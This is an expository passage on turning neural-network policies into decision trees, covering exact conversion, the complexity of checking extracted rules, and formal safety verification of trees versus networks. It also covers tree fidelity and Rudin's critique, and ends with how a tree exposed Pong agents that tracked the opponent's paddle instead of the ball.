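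Villani and McBurney write that a decision tree converted exactly from a network lets people fully comprehend the network's overall behaviour. That can only be true if the tree is small enough to read. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues also convert networks exactly, but they concede that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees mainly to calculate how much each input matters.

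### Branches that no input can reach

Many of the 2ⁿ combinations can never occur. Suppose the example network had a third unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5). It can be on only when h1 is on, so two of the eight combinations are impossible and the tree needs six leaves.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, keep trees small by leaving out unnecessary tests. Before adding a test for a hidden unit, their program checks whether some inputs that reach that point turn the unit on and others turn it off. If not, it skips the test. Their smallest example is a network for the mountain-car task with one hidden unit and three possible actions. Its exact tree has three leaves, two of which give the same action, so the whole policy is "if the speed is above 0.001, push right; otherwise push left".

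The saving depends mainly on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit splits the plane along a line, and 32 lines divide it into at most 529 regions. In general, n units and d inputs give at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n.

| Number of inputs | Most regions that one layer of 32 units can create |
|---|---|
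| 2 | 529 |
| 4 | 41,449 |
| 8 | 15,033,173 |
| 32 or more | 4,294,967,296 |

Each further layer can divide every region again. For a mountain-car network with two layers of 32 units, Chang and colleagues' bound is about 1.1 million leaves, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on-off combinations of the 64 units. They converted each network they tried in under a minute, and their program avoided a larger share of leaves in networks with more layers. The trees grew faster for cart-pole, which has four inputs, than for mountain car, which has two. When a network has as many inputs as units in a layer, the bound equals the number of combinations.

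Typical networks stay well below the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of combinations is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of the number of layers. For 64 units and two inputs, this is 4,096. In their experiments, the count stayed close to the bound throughout training, even when networks had to memorise data, which should increase it. But the number of inputs is again the exponent, so the bound is of little use for a network that takes an image as input.

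An agent may also visit only a small part of the possible states. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to control simulated robots and converted them into trees. A network with six hidden units gives a tree with at most 64 leaves. For networks with 32 units, they kept only the branches that the agent reached while running. The table compares these trees with copied trees of the same depth as the six-unit ones. The copied trees test single features but also have a linear formula in each leaf.

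| | Copied single-feature tree | Exact tree, 6 units | Pruned tree, 32 units | Combinations reached in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,485 | 7,741 | 11,428 | about 2,000 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,052 | 3,715 | 3,749 | about 700 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,600 | 4,797 | 5,238 | about 340 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,505 | 4,263 | 5,665 | about 2,200 |
| Pendulum | −225 | −137 | −142 | about 260 |

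The 32-unit agents used at most a few thousand of the 4.3 billion possible combinations. The hopper needed hardly more than the six-unit network. This suggests getting around Thrun's objection by training a network small enough to convert instead of compressing a large one. But Orfanos and Lelis assumed, without testing, that their trees were readable. An unfamiliar state could also lead to a branch that the agent did not reach in 100 runs, so the pruned tree can differ from the network in such a state.

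The same caution applies to the fastest conversion program. Monke and colleagues build only the branches that training cases reach, so the tree cannot have more leaves than there are training cases. From their measurements, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. By the same extrapolation, an earlier exact program would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The resulting tree is exact for every combination it contains, but it has no formula for a new combination until the program adds the branches for it.

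### How hard it is to check a rule

A short list of rules may describe a network and still be difficult to confirm. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm studies how much computation it takes to decide whether rules hold for a network. The problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rules use single-feature tests, weighted sums or M-of-N conditions.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network gives a different answer from the rule. A problem in co-NP is co-NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in co-NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for a co-NP-complete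 problem or proved that none exists.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values for a, b and c that satisfy them all. Each clause has a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. With three clauses, the output unit adds these values, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so it gives 1 if all three clauses hold and 0 if any fails. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so checking the rule is as hard as solving the puzzle.

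When such a puzzle has no solution, Wurm's network outputs zero for every input in the relevant range. The short rule "always zero" describes it exactly, but confirming that rule may take a very long time. The hardness result therefore does not determine how long the rules are. The odd-or-even network, by contrast, needs a very long list of rules, but each takes only one run to check.

Worst-case hardness also means only that no known method is fast on every network, so individual networks can still be easy to check. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies the complementary question of whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that "yes" answers have short proofs and that a fast method would again solve every problem of the same type. It remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one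 output. The paper also shows that the difficulty comes from determining which ReLU units are on. Once that is fixed, a single linear program answers the question, so a network with ten such units needs at most 1,024 linear programs. The work grows with the number of combinations, which also makes the exact tree large.

Wurm then considers lists of rules. A list is consistent if some network could satisfy every rule in it, and exhaustive if it leaves only one possible output for every input. "If x ≤ 0, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because it doesn't restrict the output for positive x. Adding "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" makes it exhaustive. Deciding whether a list has either property is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP.

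He also proves that if a finite list of rules is consistent and exhaustive, the network that obeys it must give the same output for every input. If the output equals x, for example, the rule "if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, so is the output" would also allow an output of 0.45 at x = 0.5. Adding rules narrows the range of allowed outputs, but no finite number of rules reduces it to a single value for every input. The theorem applies only to rules that give a range for a numerical output, though Wurm presents it as a limit of extracted rules in general. It doesn't cover rules whose conclusion is a formula, such as "the output is 2x² − 1", or rules that only have to give the network's class.

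In 1996 Golea showed that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared trees and networks on questions about a single case with yes-or-no inputs. One question concerns "sufficient reasons", sets of input values that fix the answer whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is a sound rule that covers the case. In Craven's five-input network, for example, "x1 and x2 and not x5" is a sufficient reason for an answer of 1.

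| Question | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Believed harder than NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Fast | Believed harder still |

Trees do better on every row, although even for a tree no known method always finds the shortest reason quickly. Under a further assumption about complexity, Barceló and colleagues also show that the first question is easier for some networks with 6 layers than for similar ones with 36. They note that their results cover only worst cases and single decisions, and that complexity is not the same as being understandable to people.

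"Fast" in the tree column means fast relative to the size of the tree. If converting a network produces a tree with a billion leaves, a method that visits each leaf once counts as fast but is still useless. In practice, trees have the advantage only when they are not much larger than the networks they replace.

### Features that mean something

The discussion so far applies to inputs that are meaningful enough to name in a rule. VIPER's Pong tree tested the position and speed of the ball, and it still needed 769 nodes. When the inputs are pixels, even very simple facts take long rules to express.

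Suppose a screen has 10 × 10 pixels and the ball fills one of them. If the row of the ball is an input, one test shows whether the ball is in the top half. A tree that tests single pixels needs 50 tests, since each one rules out only one position. A weighted sum can do it in one step by adding up the 50 pixels in the top half, and a network's first layer does this kind of calculation well. To tell which way the ball is moving, the tree would also have to compare two images.

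Exact conversion does not help much here. Monke and colleagues extend it to convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images and apply the same small filter at every position. But the tree needs a separate test for each position, so one 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 pixel image adds 676 levels. A common next step, picking the largest value in each block of four, takes up to six more comparisons per block. Monke and colleagues say their program may still be too slow or need too much memory for image tasks.

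Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that decision trees that imitate agents work with symbolic inputs but do not scale to pixels. They describe an alternative that keeps the part of the network that processes the image and explains each action by comparing the current situation with a stored example, or prototype. For instance, "the agent brakes because this situation resembles that one". Earlier versions needed a person to choose the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang select them automatically from recorded runs, one real situation for each action, and report that the agent performs about as well as with hand-chosen prototypes.

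An earlier image classifier, ProtoTree, combines prototypes with a decision tree. Each node measures how closely the image matches a learned prototype. Such a tree can be short, but a network still computes the similarity, so the rules are compact only because their conditions hide most of the calculation. The same is true of VIPER's Pong tree if a network has to find the ball.

Language poses the same difficulty in another form. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 pieces. A test such as "the twelfth piece is 'not'" is of little use, because adding a word at the start shifts the position of every piece after it. Researchers have therefore defined their own features. Ozaki and colleagues' trees for BERT models, for example, tested only the occupation, period and place in one sentence pattern, so they describe only a narrow part of each model's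 behavior.

Singh and colleagues' decision trees for OthelloGPT went further into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The trees tested the state of the board, although the network received only a list of moves. They described 45% of the units in one layer well, but that figure does not measure how many of the network's predictions they could explain. The board also supplied meaningful features of a kind that ordinary text lacks. Neither study produced a set of rules for a whole language model.

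### Rules for part of the behaviour

Thrun doubted that a compact set of rules could accurately describe a whole complex network, but many users need less than that. One option is to accept less accurate rules. Orfanos and Lelis trained a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit, and the exactly equivalent tree had one test and two formulas, all weighted sums of position and speed. Speed dominated nearly all of these sums, so they simplified the policy by hand to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". This lowered the score from 92.8 to 92.2, still above the 90 that counts as solving the task. Chang and colleagues' network for a similar version of the task reduced to almost the same rule.

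That task is easy, and a short approximation will not always be so close. On the half-cheetah task, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network.

The other option is to keep the rules exact and limit where they apply. This takes little computation for a ReLU network. Running the network once on an input shows which units are on, which determines both the formula and the region where it holds, so there is no need to search the other combinations of on and off units. In the example with two hidden units, the input (0.9, 0.5) turns both on, so the rule is "if x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, the output is 2x2 − 1". For a network with 1,000 units, the rule starts with 1,000 conditions, although many may be redundant, and the region may be so small that hardly any other real case falls inside it.

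Thrun's own rules were larger regions of this kind. The first ten rules for the robot arm covered 30% of all joint positions, which is enough for someone who wants to know some positions that the network certainly classes as safe. They are little help for working close to the table, where even 10,000 rules left gaps.

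## Whether safety is easier to prove for a tree than for a network

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next state, so proving it safe takes more than proving rules about single inputs, which is what Thrun did. The proof requires a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a model of how each action changes the state. It must show that no run from any starting state reaches an unsafe one.

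Bastani and colleagues expected safety to be easier to prove for a tree than for a network. If every test in the tree uses a single feature, each leaf covers a box of states and gives one action for the whole box. If each action also has a linear effect, the next state is a linear function of the current one throughout the box. A question about the policy then becomes a set of linear inequalities for each leaf. A ReLU network also has a fixed formula in each region of its input space, but it can have far more regions than a tree has leaves.

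Suppose a robot must not fall off either end of a track 10 metres long, and it follows this tree once per step:

```
if position <= 3: move 1 metre right
else if position <= 7: stay
else: move 1 metre left
```

From positions 0 to 3 the robot moves to positions 1 to 4. From 3 to 7 it stays where it is, and from 7 to 10 it moves to 6 to 9. All the resulting positions are on the track, so a robot that starts on the track is still on it after one step. The same argument applies to every later step. "The robot is on the track" is an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true, so checking a single step is enough to prove that the robot will always be safe.

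### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

A state in the toy version of Pong consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the longest it can take to travel the height of the screen twice. If this is true, the ball never gets past the paddle.

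Linear conditions describe one step of the game, each giving the next state for one leaf and one way the ball can move or bounce. Forty copies of these conditions describe 40 steps. The claim to be proved is that a ball starting in the upper half is there again at at least one of the next 40 steps. A further condition states the opposite, that the ball starts in the upper half and is there at none of them. Z3, a general-purpose solver, either finds numbers that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist, which proves the claim. The tree has 16 leaves, so there are up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Z3 avoids listing them all by discarding many at once when their conditions conflict.

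Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. By studying this case, the researchers found a part of the state space where the tree's action was clearly bad, and they added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. They also tried leaving the tree unchanged and lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the tree never loses.

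The added test changes the policy only in the region it describes, a practical advantage over retraining a network, which can change its actions anywhere. The proof assumes that the tree receives the ball's exact position, so it would not cover the mistakes of a separate program that had to find the ball on a screen. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of how the game moves from one state to the next, so they could not try to prove that the tree never loses.

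The cart-pole proof shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. It covers all starts in which the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed are within 0.05 of zero. It also replaces the true physics with a linear approximation, which is close as long as the pole is nearly upright. Z3 finished the proof in 1.5 seconds. This was much easier than Pong, because a tree with two actions allows only 1,024 sequences of actions over ten steps.

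Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the cart-pole system is stable, meaning that it settles at its target from any nearby start. Keeping the pole up does not require this, and neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. They therefore proved stability for a tree copied from a classical controller, with a linear function at each of its two leaves. The proof is evidence that a tree can be verified, but this tree did not come from a network.

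The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. For example, if a position x changes at a rate of −x, then V = x² works, because it changes at a rate of −2x². For cart-pole, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" approximates the physics with a fifth-degree polynomial and searches for a quadratic V. To prove that V always decreases, it uses an optimisation method that shows a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

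This took 3.9 seconds and produced a stable region that includes every state in which all four quantities are within 0.03 of the target. For comparison, they ran a method that checks the state space piece by piece, which they believed was the only option for networks. After more than ten minutes, it had covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the first.

The proof uses only the leaf whose box contains the target, and inside that box the policy is an ordinary linear controller. The method takes the region where this controller is stable and keeps the part inside the box. This leaves a small gap, because a state in that part could cross into the other leaf's box before it settles, and the proof does not cover what happens there. Keeping only states where V is below a limit, set low enough that all of them are inside the box, would close the gap.

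### The distance to a different action

Even without a model of the environment, one can calculate how far a state is from the nearest state where the policy acts differently. Bastani and colleagues call a policy robust at a state if its action stays the same when each quantity in the state changes by up to ε. For a tree, one calculates the distance from the state to the box of each leaf with a different action, and takes the smallest. The distance to a box is the largest change in any single quantity needed to move the state into the box.

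In slides for a talk, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, give this tree for cart-pole:

```
if angle <= −0.014: push left
else if angular speed <= −0.201: push left
else: push right
```

In a state with an angle of 0.02 and an angular speed of 0.1, the tree pushes right. The angle would have to fall by 0.034 to reach the first leaf, and the angular speed would have to fall by 0.301 to reach the second. The distance to the nearer leaf is therefore 0.034, and the action stays the same if each of the four quantities changes by less than that.

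At an angle of −0.03 and an angular speed of −0.3, the tree pushes left. The second leaf also pushes left, so reaching it wouldn't change the action. Reaching the third leaf requires both a rise of 0.016 in the angle and a rise of 0.099 in the angular speed, so the distance is the larger of the two, 0.099.

Bastani and colleagues tested the Atari Pong tree at five random states by solving a linear program for each leaf with a different action. Each state took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They then tested a network at the same states with Reluplex, a program published in 2017 for verifying ReLU networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It was also less precise, giving distances to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

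However, the tree and the network were different policies. The tree was a copy of a network that plays from screen images, while Reluplex tested a separate network trained on the same symbolic state as the tree. The times therefore show that this tree was much easier to analyse than this network, but not how much time extraction saves for a given policy.

Verification time also depends on the size of the tree. Plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play perfectly, and checking each state for that tree took 36 to 40 seconds, longer than the fastest Reluplex run. Much of this time was probably avoidable, since finding the distance to a box takes only a few subtractions and no linear program.

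Robustness is also a much weaker property than safety. A Pong policy that always moves left would lose the game, but it is robust because no change to the state alters its action.

### Whether the proof carries over to the network

A proof about a tree applies to the network it copies only if the two choose the same actions wherever the proof depends on them. Bastani and colleagues report that the tree's counterexample in toy Pong was not a counterexample for the original network, and that they could not tell whether the network had others. The proof about the repaired tree therefore does not show that the network is safe. This does not matter for VIPER, because the tree replaces the network.

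*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) uses trees to draw conclusions about networks that still steer the simulated drones themselves. The drones exchange messages while they capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. With five drones, each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests and agreed with its network on 97.9% of held-out cases. The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a system with random steps.

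They checked 18 properties, each with a required probability, and 16 met the requirement, including all five about safety. For example, the calculated risk of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets within 200 steps only 43.8% of the time, short of the required 50%. The calculations took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven, so trees that are too large to read can still be practical to check.

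These results are estimates, not proofs. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of drones, so the researchers checked two drones at a time and replaced the others with a statistical model fitted to 1,000 recorded runs. They then added up the collision risks for all ten pairs. The sum is an upper limit for the whole group only if the risk for each pair is correct. For seven drones, they calculated a risk of 0.41% and put the worst possible error from the fitted model at 1.68 percentage points. They wrote that the total would still be well below 1%, but the two figures add up to about 2.1%.

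The study also gives a limit on how much worse the network can be than the tree:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

H is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the share of states in which the tree and the network disagree. If both start in the same state and never disagree, their runs are identical. The network can therefore do worse than the tree only in runs with at least one disagreement, which make up at most H × ε of all runs. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, H × ε is 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is useless here, since a probability can never exceed 1.

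The formula also gives the fidelity a tree would need. If the tree's risk is 0.3% and the network's must be at most 1%, then ε can be at most 0.007/200, or 0.000035, which means a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. With five drones, a disagreement between tree and network on any one drone can change the run, so each tree would need about 99.9993%. In general, no fidelity below 100% can guarantee that something never happens. The tree and the network would have to agree in every state the network can reach, except where a disagreement is provably harmless, and proving this would mean verifying the network.

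The researchers therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. This is good evidence that the networks rarely collide from random starting positions, but it would be just as good without the trees. The agreement was looser for other properties. The networks captured all three targets 48.2% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more often than the trees' model predicted.

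A safety proof for the tree also holds for the network if the two are exactly equivalent. Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the equivalent tree and leaving the network in control. In their tests, verification with the tree was up to 21 times faster than with the network on mountain car, but only up to twice as fast on cart-pole. Exact trees grow quickly with the number of inputs, so the advantage may disappear on larger tasks.

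### What network verifiers can do now

Reluplex was an early program, and network verification has improved a great deal since 2018. Researchers compare their programs in an annual competition, where the task in each problem is to determine whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, with 16 groups of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 groups.

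One group of 186 problems dates back to Reluplex and concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs. These problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement. The robustness questions about Pong are of the same kind, so they would probably take far less time today than they did with Reluplex.

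Two other groups of problems concern controllers. In one, the programs had to prove or disprove that a network controller for a simulated quadrotor is stable. The problems supply a Lyapunov function found by training and a small network that approximates the quadrotor's physics. Two programs solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Checking the state space piece by piece is therefore no longer the only way to prove a network controller stable, although this example has only 275 parameters.

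The other group tests invariants for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem comes with a learned description of a safe set of states. The programs had to prove that the set contains no unsafe states and that the controller always keeps the system inside it. Three programs solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. As with the robot on the track, an invariant makes it possible to prove that endless runs are safe by checking a single step, for networks as well as for trees. But someone has to find the invariant first, either by hand, as in toy Pong, or by training.

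The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition's winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed changes to only one pixel. It solved only 38 of 60 problems about much smaller classifiers, which the organisers had chosen to be difficult. Overall, it solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

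Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require the programs to produce proofs that others can check.

Without an invariant, a verifier has to follow all the reachable states through time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that alternates between finding limits on the network's possible actions for the current set of states and calculating where those actions can take the system before the network acts again. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) developed the first verification method for networks that adjust their actions continuously instead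 of at fixed intervals. Still, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists handling large systems and the limited range of properties that researchers can express as remaining problems for network verification.

### Following a tree through time

Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a tree over many steps is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. This is true even in a simple environment where each action just adds a fixed amount to the state. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as checking a rule against a ReLU network.

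Trees are harder to verify than networks in one respect. Many network controllers output a graded force, so similar states lead to similar forces and a set of nearby states stays together. A tree can output opposite actions for two almost identical states. When the pole is not rotating, the cart-pole tree above pushes left at an angle of −0.015 and right at −0.013. A verifier has to split any set of states that includes both and follow each piece separately. If every step split every piece in two, there would be about a billion pieces after 30 steps. Networks that choose from a list of actions have the same problem.

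Checking one step at a time can also miss a failure between steps. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, a quadrotor that must stay inside a corridor can be inside it each time the tree picks an action, yet leave briefly in between. Their method calculates a set that encloses every state the system can reach between actions. When the tree acts again, the method splits this set at the tree's thresholds and continues with each piece. They verified trees copied from networks for several control tasks, including the quadrotor. In some cases the set of reachable states stopped growing, which proved the tree safe for unlimited time.

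König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested how much VIPER's ten-step proof for cart-pole leaves out. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and chose three with nearly perfect scores, then added three trees trained directly with SYMPOL. Their verifier follows boxes of states through each tree, splitting them at the tree's thresholds. It proved all six trees safe for ten steps but none for 200. For one tree, the proof stopped at step 27.

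A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the boxes slightly overestimate the states the system can reach. But two of the VIPER trees did fail before step 200 in actual runs. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 games would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start, so verification exposed a danger that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

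König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve SYMPOL trees. When a box of states reaches an unsafe region, their program traces it back along the actions that led there and trains the tree further from those earlier states. On cart-pole, this raised the average proof length from 64 steps to at least 93 but lowered the average score over 500 steps from 496 to 423. The verifier proved no tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. Training the trees further from ordinary starting states raised the average proof length to at least 85 steps, which means that much of the improvement came from the extra training itself.

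The results were better on mountain car, which has only two state variables. At first, the trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from an average of 56% of the starting positions. After up to five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably does so from every starting position. Without the counterexamples, 46 of 60 runs did.

The most direct comparison of trees and networks is *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), in which Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained groups of trees to imitate networks and verified both on the same tasks. The tasks included a logistics problem based on work at Airbus and a robot that must not drive into a wall. Their program sorts states into groups using conditions such as "within two steps of the wall", then checks whether the policy can move from one group to another. If no chain of moves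 leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If there is such a chain, the program checks whether it can really happen and, if not, divides the groups more finely.

The program checked the moves with Marabou, a solver for networks, and Veritas, a solver for groups of trees. The trees were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify and performed about as well as the networks. Z3, which VIPER's developers had used, was slower than Veritas on all but the smallest problems, so trees may be faster to check than VIPER's verification times suggest. Marabou was not among the 13 programs in the 2026 competition, so the speed gap could be smaller with the best current network verifiers.

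## What people learn about the network from an extracted tree

A proof about a tree holds even if nobody can read the tree, but the tree explains the network only if people can follow it and its tests reflect what the network responds to. A tree with high fidelity can fail either condition, and readers then come away with a wrong idea of the network.

### One network, two trees

Suppose a network plays Pong and moves its paddle up only if the ball and the opponent's paddle are both higher than its own. The opponent follows the ball closely, so the two conditions nearly always go together. In 1,000 recorded states, the network acts as follows:

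| Ball is higher | Opponent is higher | States | Network's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 490 | Up |
| Yes | No | 10 | Down |
| No | Yes | 10 | Down |
| No | No | 490 | Down |

A tree that tests only the ball gives the wrong action in ten of the 1,000 states, so its fidelity is 99%. A tree that tests only the opponent also has 99% fidelity. The first describes a player that follows the ball, and the second describes one that follows the opponent, but neither description fits the network. A tree with both tests would match the network exactly, but a strict size limit would exclude the second test because it corrects only ten answers.

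The choice of tree matters once the states change. If the opponent always stays low, the network always moves down. The tree that tests the opponent's position still matches the network's action every time, but the tree that tests the ball's position is wrong whenever the ball is higher, perhaps half the time.

The extracted tree can depend on which states happen to be sampled. In a new sample, the ball alone might be higher in 12 states and the opponent alone in 8. CART would then test the opponent's position, because that test makes 8 mistakes instead of 12. If the numbers were reversed, it would test the ball's position.

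Readers can learn little about this kind of instability from published scores. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes INTERPRETER, a copying program. Most of the paper's experiments repeat the extraction three to five times. The paper reports how the scores vary between runs, but not whether the trees use the same tests.

Two versions of another study show how different the trees can look. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extracted a tree from a network that plays the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, and the tree in their worked example tests features 12, 4 and 2. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extracted a tree for the same game and training algorithm, but the tree in their example tests features 13, 7 and 11. This isn't a clean test of stability, because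 the first tree came from 36 specially chosen states and the second from every state the network visited. The networks were probably different too, since their feature values differ so much in scale.

Trepan's invented cases would help with the Pong example because Trepan draws each feature separately. The tests on the ball and the opponent would then give different results in half of the cases instead of 2%. Each one-test tree would have only 75% fidelity, making it obvious that both tests are needed. But the same method also produced cases of pregnant men, for which the network's answers were meaningless.

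### A perfect copy of a known rule

In one experiment, the true reasons for the actions are known because INTERPRETER copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, respectively. The extracted tree reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy.

Yet none of its tests uses the date alone. Each subtracts some quantity from "nitrogen", and the main test is whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. If nitrogen means the total applied so far, as seems likely from the numbers, this test is true on day 45, when the total is 27 (27 − 45 = −18), and again on day 80, when the total is 62 (62 − 80 = −18). A single threshold works for both dates because of a coincidence in the schedule. If somebody had already applied 40 units by day 45, the expert's calendar would still schedule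 fertiliser for that day, but following the tree would delay it until day 58.

An agricultural expert confirmed that the tree's most influential features made agronomic sense. This is only limited support for the tree, since the features can be sensible even when the rule built from them differs from the expert's.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin made the general case against explaining one model with another in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it could replace the model. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong for some inputs, and a user cannot tell which. Even where the answers match, the explanation may rely on different features than the model does.

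Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores and found that race still had an effect after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. If its scores depend on age in a more complicated way than the simple model allows, race could appear to matter because it is correlated with age.

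Vamshi and Yang similarly write that trees imitating a reinforcement learning agent often fail to show its underlying reasoning, citing later work by Rudin and colleagues.

For states like those in the sample, a description of the network's behaviour can be useful without describing the mechanism. Craven's elevator tree, for example, shows roughly when a car stops, whatever the hidden units compute. But such a description doesn't help predict what the network will do when the opponent stops following the ball, because that depends on which feature the network uses.

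Rudin's objection is also much weaker when the tree replaces the network, as in VIPER, because the tree's tests then determine each action. Those tests may still be bad, whether copied from the network or introduced during extraction, but a reader can see and change them.

A tree can also suggest hypotheses about the network. If the tree tests a suspicious feature, researchers can change that feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The best-known fault found this way was in a network trained to play Pong.

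### The Pong agents that followed the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to play Atari games from lists of objects and relations between them, such as distances and speeds. They then used VIPER to turn each network into a tree. In Pong, they followed the tree's path for one state and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the tree made little use of information about the ball.

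The reason is that the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both positions over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

To check this, they tested the agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Their own agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks that play from screen images, from which nobody had extracted a tree. The tree had therefore led them to a fault that other networks shared.

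However, a network might fail when the opponent is hidden even if it normally follows the ball, because an image without a second paddle is unlike anything in the training data. A second version of the game avoids this problem by leaving the opponent visible but stopping it after each return, and many policies did badly on that version too. Together, the two tests strongly suggest that the networks relied on the opponent.

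Importance maps, an older method of explanation, had not revealed the fault. They highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision. In Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring, but a map doesn't show how the network uses each object.

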